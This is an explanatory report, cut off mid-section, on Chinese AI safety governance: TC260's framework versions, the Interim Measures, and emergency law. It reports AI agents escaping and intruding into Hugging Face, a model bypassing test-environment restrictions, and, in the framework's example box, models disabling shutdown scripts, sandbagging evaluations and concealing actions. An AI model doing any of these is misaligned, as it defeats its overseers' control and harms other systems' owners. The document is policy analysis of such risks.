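# Chinese proposals for frontier AI emergency response and risk information sharing

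## Who makes China's AI safety rules, and what they have mostly covered

Since 2024, Chinese standards bodies, legal scholars, officials and scientists have proposed ways of handling serious AI incidents. The proposals cover how to detect an incident, who should be told, who takes charge, and what China could tell other countries about the risks it finds. Many of them concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. President Xi Jinping also told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

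China already had detailed AI rules by then, but most of them deal more narrowly with the text, images and video that AI services produce.

### The agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content and AI services. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The agency also oversees two technical bodies. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI safety standards. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, monitors cybersecurity incidents and coordinates the technical response to them.

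The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the telecoms and software industries. It was one of seven bodies that issued the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the main binding rules for chatbots and image generators.

TC260 writes its standards with help from companies they apply to. Contributors to its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI, alongside CNCERT, several universities and a research institute of the police ministry. In 2026 the committee set up a working group dedicated to AI safety. Concordia AI, a social enterprise, interpreted this in its newsletter AI Safety in China as a sign that more national standards may come faster.

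### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so translators into English have to choose between them. English-speaking specialists often use "safety" for accidents and unforeseen behaviour and "security" for deliberate attack or abuse. TC260's own English title for its 2024 requirements uses "security". The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote "safety" in most places because they judged that the document mainly concerns accidents.

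Because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", a change in English translation can look like a change of policy. In July 2024 a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. AI Safety in China pointed out that the official English version said "safety", where translations of some earlier documents had said "security". That difference is weak evidence of a change in policy.

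The word also covers politics. According to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six principal risks from AI in September 2026, including the threat to the security of China's political regime. A Chinese text on "AI safety" may therefore deal with runaway models, hacked servers or criticism of the Party, and often with all three.

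Foreign analysts disagree about how much to read into the term. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports Matt Sheehan's view that official use of the term has begun to include international concerns, including existential risk, but urges caution about that interpretation. It describes a safety pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 as a case of "imagined convergence". The term alone cannot settle the dispute, so it is more useful to look at what each document tells people to do and whether compliance is mandatory.

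### What binds a company

Chinese rules carry different levels of authority, and the AI documents span the full range. They run from laws passed by the national legislature to academics' suggestions for what a future law might contain, such as the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

| Rung | Who issues it | AI example | Does it bind a company? |
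|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI clause since the October 2025 revision | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council (the cabinet) | Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025, with one article on generative AI training data | Yes |
| Departmental measure | One or more ministries or agencies | Interim Measures for generative AI, 2023 | Yes |
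| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State standards authorities | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | Yes |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | State standards authorities | GB/T 45654-2025, basic security requirements for generative AI services | Not by itself |
| Practice guide | TC260 | The Response Guide of September 2025, on security emergencies in generative AI services | No |
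| Framework | TC260 | The AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in 2024 | No |
| Scholars' draft | Academics | Model AI Law, 2023 | No |

Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and government rules (which include departmental measures) can create administrative penalties. The Standardization Law requires compliance with mandatory standards. Practice guides are not binding under either law, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring one.

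Recommended standards are formally voluntary, but regulators can give them practical force. TC260's 2024 requirements were a technical document, one step short of a national standard. Yet they call for providers to carry out a specified assessment and submit the report when they file a service with the regulator, which can use the requirements as a reference for judging the result. A company that wants its filing accepted therefore has a strong reason to follow them. GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of that document and covers the same 31 risks. It is less certain how well this works in practice. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) expresses doubt that companies rushing to release new models will always heed the standards. A practice guide could gain force in the same way, but only if a regulator tied some approval to it.

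China has no national AI law, and its existing national laws contain little on AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the new clause in the Cybersecurity Law as covering risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, but AI Safety in China found that it adds no legal requirements. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning commission, promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up "foundational" and comprehensive AI legislation, but gives no date for it.

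Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that after its generative AI rules, CAC held back from new binding law and kept its influence through TC260's frameworks. However, AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that CAC and four other agencies issued a binding regulation on AI companions in April 2026, with tighter protection for children than in the draft. This regulation, too, concerns interactions between chatbots and their users.

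### Content security and the 2023 Interim Measures

Content security, the control of illegal, false or politically harmful material, is the oldest concern of Chinese internet regulation. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. The Interim Measures are an example of this control.

The executive issued the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) without a vote of the legislature. A CAC office meeting approved the measures on 23 May 2023 and six other bodies agreed, according to the order at the head of the official text. They took effect that August. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene or false and harmful. It also covers discrimination, intellectual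 property and privacy. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of online information content, so a company is responsible for its chatbot's output.

Article 17 sets out the main check before release. Providers must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if their services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most public chatbots.

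TC260's 2024 requirements list 31 risks for the assessment to cover, 29 of which are kinds of illegal or "unhealthy" information. A provider must sample each source of training data before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5% of the material contains such information. It must also maintain a library of banned keywords, a bank of questions for testing the model's answers, and another for testing its refusals. The pass rate is the percentage of samples that contain none of the 31 risks.

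In one sentence on long-term risks, the same document asks providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of generative AI for writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. But the assessment chapter covers only training data, generated content and refusals, so a provider could complete the assessment without testing for self-replication. The first draft of the national standard that followed left out long-term risks.

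Article 14 applies after a service is released. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. If it discovers a user employing the service for illegal activities, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records, and report to the authorities. Penalties come mostly from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, or suspend the service if the provider refuses to make them or the case is serious.

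Regulators pursue this kind of harm on a large scale. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a single campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content by early September 2026 and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The cases CAC published included platforms hosting AI characters whose dialogue was sexually explicit or otherwise harmful to minors. Article 14 is well suited to typical content incidents like this. The harm is in the text, so the provider can stop the output, delete what remains and retrain the model.

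### An incident with no unlawful text

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI escaped and intruded into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as running programs or operating websites.) The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions both this intrusion and a case from the following month, in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. Both incidents would be serious even if nobody had read any prohibited text.

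If a Chinese developer's agent broke into another company's network in the same way, the Interim Measures might not apply. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, and an agent can escape during internal testing, before release. If the agent were part of a public service, the developer would have gone through the assessment, but that assessment checks a sample of the model's answers for forbidden material, not whether the model can break into a server.

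The reporting duty in Article 14 also fits poorly. It applies to illegal content or to a user who is doing something illegal, and an agent acting on its own in somebody else's network may involve neither. The article's remedies, such as deleting a bad answer, are wrong for this case too, because the developer would need to shut the agent down, close any access it had gained and warn the victim.

Article 14 does not tell developers to report an escaped agent, or how quickly to do so. A regulator could stretch the text to cover such an incident, but only after it happened. Article 2 covers "other content", which might include attack code, and Article 4 bans content that endangers national security. Chinese cybersecurity law also covers network intrusions, regardless of which rules govern the AI service.

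Three terms describe problems that the content rules handle poorly. *Loss of control* is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The July intrusion was a limited case, and Zhang and colleagues describe an extreme one in which a system evades its creators, acquires resources and copies itself to amass power.

A *dangerous capability* is a model's ability to do something that could cause mass harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. A model can have such an ability for months before anyone uses it, so a rule that applies only after the model produces unlawful output will address the danger late.

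An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it and the developer cannot recall it. Chinese companies release many of these models, and they can be useful. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the July intrusion after more tightly restricted American models proved less helpful. But open weights also weaken Article 14, because a developer cannot stop generation on someone else's computer.

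Zhang and colleagues accept that China's current measures are aimed mainly at content and security harms and only secondarily at catastrophe, but they are hopeful because assessment before release, continuous monitoring and rapid response could be extended to worse dangers. They have a point, because a regulator that can already make companies test a model before release does not need a new institution to make them test it for hacking ability. It does need different tests and a reporting duty triggered by something other than text.

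Officials have started to address risks beyond unlawful content. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 CAC jointly issued guidelines for AI agents, which name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and call on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Would the emergency and information-sharing proposals made since 2024 cover an AI system that breaks into other people's computers without producing unlawful content, or do they mostly extend content security to a new technology?

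## What the AI Safety Governance Framework says, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework is TC260's catalogue of the harms AI can cause, with measures against them and advice for the people who build, run, and use AI systems. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. None of the three versions is binding. They are relevant to emergencies because they cover AI that escapes human control, helps people make weapons, or attacks computer networks, as well as unlawful output, the main subject of the Interim Measures.

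TC260 led the drafting of version 1.0 and gathered suggestions from companies and researchers, according to Geopolitechs. CNCERT led the drafting of version 2.0 (September 2025) under the CAC's guidance, and Sheehan and Singer point out that its acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance. The announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre as drafters, alongside unnamed institutes and companies. It does not mention CNCERT, which has the most experience of emergencies, though CNCERT may be among the unnamed institutes.

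### AI that escapes human control

The earliest warning about AI escaping human control is a single sentence in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). Section 3.2.4(c) describes a risk that future AI will acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try "to seize control from humans". TC260 classed this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and changing views on employment, fertility and education.

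Version 2.0 has almost the same list, but TC260 added that nobody can rule out sudden, "beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" that lead to these behaviours (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). This matters for emergency planning because a regulator can watch steady growth in abilities and prepare when the danger gets close, but the means of stopping a system have to exist before a sudden jump.

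TC260 also added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The appendix begins with human control, and Sheehan and Singer quote its call for people to "retain the final decision-making authority". Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

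Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, went further in a commentary that Sheehan and Singer cite. He credited version 2.0 with bringing existential risks, such as AI-designed weapons and uncontrollable AI, into policy considerations. But version 1.0 already included both. It is fairer to say that version 2.0 turned one of the last entries in a list of risks into a principle for the entire document.

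The larger change came in 2026. In its preface, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 describes a self-accelerating trend that has already appeared, in which models optimise themselves and improve recursively. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. The two earlier versions placed this kind of danger in the future.

Section 2.1.1(d) of version 3.0 covers model behaviour that departs from what people expect. To complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security protections. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 lists this as a model defect, alongside hallucination (made-up output).

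TC260 then gives a box of examples, which it attributes to industry reports. Some models, when ordered to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation. In other cases, models exploited flaws in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. The box names no company or model, but the last example closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

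These examples expose weaknesses in the older remedies. A test result is less reliable if the model can recognise the test, and TC260 acknowledges in the same box that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. The shutdown example also casts doubt on the "circuit breakers and one-click control" that version 2.0 proposed for extreme situations, because a software switch is only useful if the model cannot access it.

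The term "loss of control" (失控) needs some care. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. In ordinary Chinese it can mean either that a thing no longer works as people intend or that people have lost the ability to manage it. TC260 uses the term in several ways:

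- in section 3.2.2(a) of version 1.0, for AI systems that fail because of improper use or outside attack;
- in version 2.0, for losing control over knowledge of weapons;
- in section 2.2.2(d) of version 3.0, for a single robot that malfunctions and may disrupt the group it works with;
- in section 1.5 of version 3.0, for agents' behaviour.

Only some of these refer to the frontier danger, so how often the phrase appears is a poor measure of TC260's concern about that danger.

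### Weapons

The framework has covered weapons misuse since TC260's version 1.0. Section 3.2.2(c) of that version covers AI that greatly lowers the skill non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also covers cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically. TC260 proposed keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training data (section 4.1.2(c)) and tracing the end use of AI systems (section 4.2.2(b)).

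Version 2.0 says that models learn from broad collections of text that may include the basic science behind such weapons, and that some systems can also look up documents while they answer. It warns that extremists or terrorists could use both to learn how to make a weapon. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge, which has both civilian and military uses.

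The quoted remedy is to exclude sensitive data about these weapons from training. TC260 had recommended this in nearly the same words a year earlier, and it doesn't fit the new diagnosis very well. Ordinary chemistry and biology texts contain much of the basic knowledge, so a filter for sensitive material would miss it. A model that can search for documents could also retrieve what the filter removed. Tracing final uses also works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer cannot see who is running a copy or why.

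Section 2.2.3(a) of version 3.0 extends the concern about cyber weapons to include autonomous ones that attackers could build and spread. For biological weapons, the only evidence is a diplomatic statement, which is much weaker. The day after the release, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assesses the risk that people will use AI to make biological weapons. According to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was working to prevent misuse and cited version 3.0's updated list of risks and measures. He did not point to any provision on biological weapons, so his answer does not show how the framework treats them.

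### Open models and autonomous cyberattack

In section 5.5 of version 1.0, published in 2024, TC260 recommended releasing AI technology under open-source terms to make China's supply chain more secure. It came closest to warning about open source in section 3.2.1(e), which covers security flaws that pass from a base model to the products others build on it.

Version 2.0 covers misuse in more detail. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warns that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer were less impressed by the countermeasure, which is simply to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. That could help a company that has inherited a flaw by accident, but it would not stop a criminal from removing the safeguards.

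By 2026 TC260 had described the problem more exactly. According to version 3.0 of its framework (section 2.1.1(b)), people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and no update can repair every copy. This is the central difficulty with open weights for emergency response. The same entry also criticises closed models, because their makers alone set the safety rules and outsiders find it hard to audit them.

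Version 3.0 also restricts how people download and use open models. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces a state television interview in which the interviewer said that the framework sets out prohibited acts and draws "red lines" for them. These terms are unusually strong for a document without legal force.

The treatment of cyberattacks changed in another way. In version 1.0, the attackers are people who use AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code or send phishing emails (section 3.2.1(d)). Version 3.0 gives cyberattacks their own category, section 2.2.3, in which the attacker may also be the AI system itself. Section 2.2.3(a) covers criminals who launch complex attacks by giving instructions in everyday language. Section 2.2.3(b) covers the risk that defences based on fixed rules and known samples may fail against an AI that changes its tactics.

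Section 2.2.3(c) fits the July intrusion best. It describes an agent that breaks the rules while working towards a legitimate goal, forms an intention to attack without any human prompt, and carries out the attack. TC260 warns that, in serious cases, this could cause large-scale cybersecurity incidents with no advance warning. Article 14 of the Interim Measures, the binding rule, handles this kind of incident badly because it depends on either unlawful text or a criminal user, and the incident may involve neither.

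Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, sees agents as a structural change. He said in the interview that earlier internet governance dealt mostly with real-world conduct and information that people brought into cyberspace, whereas agents' actions can begin in cyberspace and affect the physical world.

### The balance between content and frontier dangers

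A count of entries gives a rough idea of TC260's priorities. Version 1.0 lists 26 risks. Five of them mainly concern content:

- harmful or poisoned training data;
- illegal, false or biased output;
- AI-made material that people mistake for real;
- "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their existing preferences;
- "cognitive warfare", meaning the use of AI to spread propaganda and interfere in other countries.

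Three entries concern the frontier dangers of cyberattack, weapons and uncontrollable AI. Content risks make up about a fifth of the list and frontier dangers a ninth. Most of the other entries cover ordinary problems such as bias, data leaks and chip supply interruptions. The boundaries are debatable, and content would have six entries if hallucination counted as a content risk.

Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. If weapons knowledge, malicious open models and AI that competes with humans for control are one entry each, they make up about a tenth of the list. Catastrophic risks make up at least that share, since this count leaves out cyberattack. Sheehan and Singer also describe the Party's focus on "information content risks" as unwavering, so the new material on catastrophe did not displace concerns about content.

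Version 3.0 (2026) lists 17 inherent risks, meaning those that come from the technology itself. One of them, models that deceive evaluators and refuse instructions, is a frontier danger. None of the 13 inherent risks in version 1.0 was a frontier danger. The chapter on risks from using AI, which used to open with content security, now opens with eleven entries on agents, robots and cyberattack.

The 17 inherent risks and these eleven include four on frontier dangers, or one in seven, a modest rise from version 1.0. This count leaves out about four more pages of the chapter on risks from use, so the proportion for the complete document could be higher or lower. An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine of the document's 48 Chinese pages.

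The opening principles have also changed. Section 1.1 of version 1.0 promises timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development. For now, TC260 calls only for study of shared guidelines for dealing with "catastrophic risks" from AI.

### Grading the risks

TC260 wants stricter safety measures for larger risks. In section 5.1 of version 1.0, it proposed sorting AI systems by their features, functions and uses, but it set no levels. Version 2.0 introduced a scale. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

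Three factors determine the level: the *application scenario* (what people use the system for and where), the *level of intelligence* (how capable it is), and the *application scale* (how widely people use it). Section 1.2 of version 3.0 keeps all three and calls for measures that match the resulting grade.

Suppose a provincial electricity company uses an AI agent to redirect power when a line fails. The scenario is critical infrastructure, where one wrong decision could cut off a hospital. The level of intelligence is high, because the agent plans several steps and operates equipment. The scale is large, because millions of people depend on the grid. "Major" seems a reasonable grade, and "extremely serious" might be right if the agent could act nationwide without an operator's approval. If a small office used the same model to summarise its meetings, the grade would probably be low.

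This is only an illustration, and a regulator could reach a different answer. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as high-level and a bit bureaucratic, and TC260 expects each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 asked organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

The method suits products better than frontier models. The power company's agent has a clear purpose and a known number of users. An experimental model in a developer's laboratory has neither, so two of the three factors are of little use in grading it. A low grade would be misleading if such a model were very good at breaking into computers.

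A different idea in section 5.1 of version 1.0 would work better here. TC260 recommended registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as those in particular sectors, and requiring them to have safety protection at every stage from design to maintenance. Such a rule could apply to a powerful model before it had any users, but TC260 did not say where the threshold should be or who would keep the register.

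All of these grades describe a risk in advance. TC260's Response Guide has a separate scale for incidents that have already happened.

### Tracking, reporting and emergency plans

The main provision on emergencies in version 1.0 is section 5.7. It proposes continuous tracking of vulnerabilities, defects, threats and safety incidents in AI software, hardware and services. Developers and service providers would take part in a mechanism for reporting and sharing information on risks and threats. The section also proposes an emergency response mechanism, with written plans and drills, to deal with incidents quickly.

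Section 5.7 covers most of what an emergency system needs, but the subject of every sentence is "we". It doesn't say which agency would collect the reports, who would see them or who would run the drills. Other sections are clearer about who should act.

| Who | What they should do | Section of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test regularly, write detailed reports with plans for improvement, and keep the ability to return to an earlier version | 6.1(f), (g), (j) |
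| Service providers | Monitor risks in real time and promptly report incidents and vulnerabilities to the "competent authorities" | 6.2(f), (h) |
| Users in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure | Be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident | 6.3(i) |
| Not stated | Equip AI systems in key sectors with efficient emergency controls | 4.2.4(b) |
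| Not stated | Track flaws in software and hardware products and repair them in time | 4.1.3(d) |
| Not stated | Set up a way for the public to complain about and report AI risks | 5.9 |

Section 6.2(h) is the most useful of these for incident reporting. It is broader than the reporting duty in the Interim Measures because it covers any safety or security incident that a provider detects while a system is operating. However, TC260 did not define "promptly", identify the competent authorities, or say what a report should contain.

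The framework has a larger gap before a model's release. Its advice to developers, in section 6.1, covers testing and test reports but includes no instruction to tell the authorities when a test goes wrong. If an agent escaped from a laboratory before release, the developer could follow all of section 6.1 and report nothing to the government. Section 5.7 describes a mechanism broad enough to cover such a case, but someone would have to build it.

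Version 1.0 also has weak provisions for stopping a system. Two of its 21 technical measures concern weapons, and none specifically addresses AI that seeks power or copies itself. The closest, section 4.2.4(b), covers emergency controls for systems in key sectors. Section 6.2(g) even calls for providers to keep a minimum level of service running during faults and attacks, which is sensible for a hospital's software but dangerous for an agent that has escaped.

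Version 2.0 added some of the missing tools. Besides the circuit breakers, Geopolitechs lists shared risk databases, checks for vulnerabilities in third-party tools during deployment, and logging while a system is running. In an emergency, investigators need logs to reconstruct what an agent did and which systems it entered. Geopolitechs also mentions returning to an earlier version during development, but developers already had similar advice in 2024.

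Sheehan and Singer found a few calls for international cooperation in version 2.0, including sharing information about AI threats as they emerge. They do not regard these calls as groundwork for any particular agreement.

TC260 also changed how it organises the advice. Version 1.0 has separate lists for developers, service providers and users. TC260 arranged the version 2.0 guidelines by stages in the life of an AI system, as SESEC explains, and version 3.0 also has separate guidelines for development, deployment, operation and use. Organising the guidelines by stage makes it easier to attach safeguards to internal testing, before there is a service or a provider. But several organisations may be involved in one stage, and each could leave the reporting to another.

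Section 1.5 of TC260's version 3.0 makes emergency response a principle but assigns no tasks. It calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, in almost the same words as Xi Jinping's April 2025 instruction. The stated purpose is to keep AI under human control at all times. The section singles out loss of control over agents as a prominent risk, so it clearly covers emergencies beyond bad content.

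According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state media outlet 央广网, government departments would concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment. Companies would carry the main responsibility and build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. Better internal rules and emergency procedures would let them find a problem, locate its source and deal with it.

In the same report, which 央广网 republished from state television's news app, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said industry associations could help spread information by publishing collections of AI safety cases and sending incident notices and other shareable knowledge to customers and security companies. After an intrusion by an agent, other companies could then look for the same weakness in their own systems. But Tang was describing what associations can do, and a company might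 hesitate to give its association an embarrassing report unless it had some protection or obligation.

### A yardstick without legal force

Regulators can use the framework even though it is not binding. In the television interview, Wen called version 3.0 a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can use to measure companies. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) similarly says the framework "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may follow when they manage AI risks. Wen also said that companies that adopt the recommendations will find it easier to win users' trust.

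An official inspecting a company under a binding law could use the framework's list of precautions to judge whether the company's own were adequate. After an accident, investigators could ask why the company had no emergency procedure when TC260 had recommended one for years. Careful companies would anticipate this and prepare. However, Wen was explaining what regulators can do, and his remarks are not evidence that any of them has used the framework this way.

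Public chatbots have to pass a security assessment before release, which gives officials an occasion to check their content against the standard. Version 3.0 of the framework describes models that resist shutdown, but the Interim Measures give officials no equivalent occasion to ask a developer for proof that its model can be shut down.

The framework is voluntary, but standards based on it can give it more force. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the US standards institute NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. Within four months of version 1.0's release, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect.

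### Carnegie's reading and the sceptics'

Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment take the framework seriously as evidence of how Chinese experts think. They read version 2.0 as a guide to future standards and perhaps regulations, and believe its main audience is in China. The CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly, a bigger international venue, was a week later. They consider its attention to open models, weapons and loss of control a real attempt to address large-scale risks early.

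They expect political content to remain the main driver of China's binding AI rules. They also judge that Beijing gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice, and that it lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

Geopolitechs is more sceptical about the first version, which it calls a "declaration" rather than a hard law, and likens version 2.0 to an "instruction manual". That comparison is fair for routine matters such as logging and version control, where an engineer could act on the advice. It is too generous for the gravest dangers, because an engineer would learn little from advice to strengthen the assessment of open models. China Media Project's caution about the word *anquan* also applies here.

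Later standards give each side some support. Labelling came first, which is mostly a content measure. This fits the sceptical view that regulators turn the framework into rules where it serves their older concerns. But TC260 began work on a grading standard within days of version 2.0, and it gave autonomous cyberattack its own entry in the next version of the framework. TC260 would have little reason to make the frontier passages more technical each year if they were only for show.

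The framework clearly has a diplomatic purpose as well. TC260 prepares each version in English, and section 1.4 of version 3.0 promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for international work. The day after the release, the foreign ministry cited version 3.0 when a reporter asked about American technology executives' calls to slow down frontier AI. This diplomatic use does not make the framework less useful within China.

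The more serious doubt is about testing. In the state television report that 央广网 republished, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors (hidden ways in) in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. He also wanted better coordination where AI overlaps with data security and personal information. The gaps he named did not include tests for whether a model can hack, deceive its evaluators or refuse to shut down.

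## The national emergency law and plan

TC260's framework calls for an AI emergency response system but puts nobody in charge of it. China already has such a system for floods, factory explosions and epidemics, and TC260 borrowed its four phases for the Response Guide. The usual Chinese summary of this system is "one plan, three systems", meaning written emergency plans backed by institutions, working procedures and laws. The Shenzhen government's *《应急预案数字化指南》解读*, a note on digital emergency plans, traces the system to the 2003 SARS outbreak, after which the central leadership ordered emergency plans at every level of government.

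### What counts as an emergency

The main statute is the Emergency Response Law (中华人民共和国突发事件应对法, revised 2024). The national legislature passed it in 2007 and rewrote it in June 2024, and the new version took effect that November. Article 2 defines an emergency as an event that happens suddenly, causes or could cause serious harm to society, and calls for emergency measures. It must also belong to one of four categories:

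- natural disasters, such as floods and earthquakes;
- accidents, such as mine collapses, oil spills and nuclear accidents;
- public health incidents, such as epidemics and food poisoning;
- social safety incidents (社会安全事件), such as terrorist attacks, mass unrest and financial shocks.

Article 2 also divides the work into four phases. In prevention and preparedness, governments register hazards, write plans and store supplies. Monitoring and warning means collecting signs of trouble and alerting people. Response and rescue begins once an emergency has happened or officials judge that one is about to happen. In recovery and reconstruction, they repair the damage and investigate the cause.

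The law has three separate four-level scales, which are easy to confuse.

| Scale | Levels, worst first | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of the event | Extraordinarily serious, major, relatively major, ordinary | Harm to society and extent |
| Warning before the event | Red, orange, yellow, blue | Urgency, how the situation is developing, possible harm |
| Level of the response | I, II, III, IV | Nature of the event, possible harm and extent |

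Social safety incidents have their own grading rules and no coloured warnings. For the other categories, the State Council or a department it chooses writes the criteria, so "major" means something different for an earthquake than for an epidemic. The grade determines which level of government takes charge. A county normally handles an ordinary event, a city a relatively major one, and a province anything worse. The central leadership can set up a national command body if necessary.

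### Who must report, and what officials can then do

Anyone who discovers an emergency, or an abnormal situation that could lead to one, must immediately tell the local government, the responsible department or a designated specialist body (Article 60). An organisation that suffers an accident must also try to contain it and report to the county government (Article 78). The county then reports to the level above, and can skip a level if necessary (Article 17). Article 61 forbids late, false, incomplete or concealed reports and any obstruction of other people's reports.

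These rules respond to gaps in the reporting system that had made information slower and less accurate, as the State Council admitted in *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明* (2021), the explanation it sent to legislators with the revision. The revision was also partly about controlling information. Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024) describes closer government surveillance of how the media cover emergencies.

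Under the law, officials face discipline for hiding an emergency if doing so has consequences. Companies face fines of 50,000 to 1 million yuan (up to about $140,000), and possible closure, under Article 96 for failures such as ignoring a known hazard that then causes a relatively major emergency. Article 96 does not list failure to report as a company offence, though a company that fails to report might still break another law.

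A government can use most of the special powers as soon as it activates an emergency response, without declaring a formal state of emergency. After an accident, the government in charge can seal off a site, ban the use of equipment, halt business activity that could make the harm worse, and require people with particular expertise to help (Article 73). It can requisition property, which it must later return or pay for. It can also demand information from companies, unless another law provides otherwise, and must keep what it receives confidential (Article 83). In a social safety incident, it can control the supply of electricity to a particular area (Article 74).

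Article 10 requires measures to be proportionate to the danger. If these measures are not enough to deal with an extraordinarily serious event, Article 103 allows the legislature's Standing Committee or the State Council to declare a state of emergency under the constitution, with further powers.

AI appears in this law only in Article 56, as one of several technologies that the state should use to manage emergencies better.

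### The one mention of AI in the national plan

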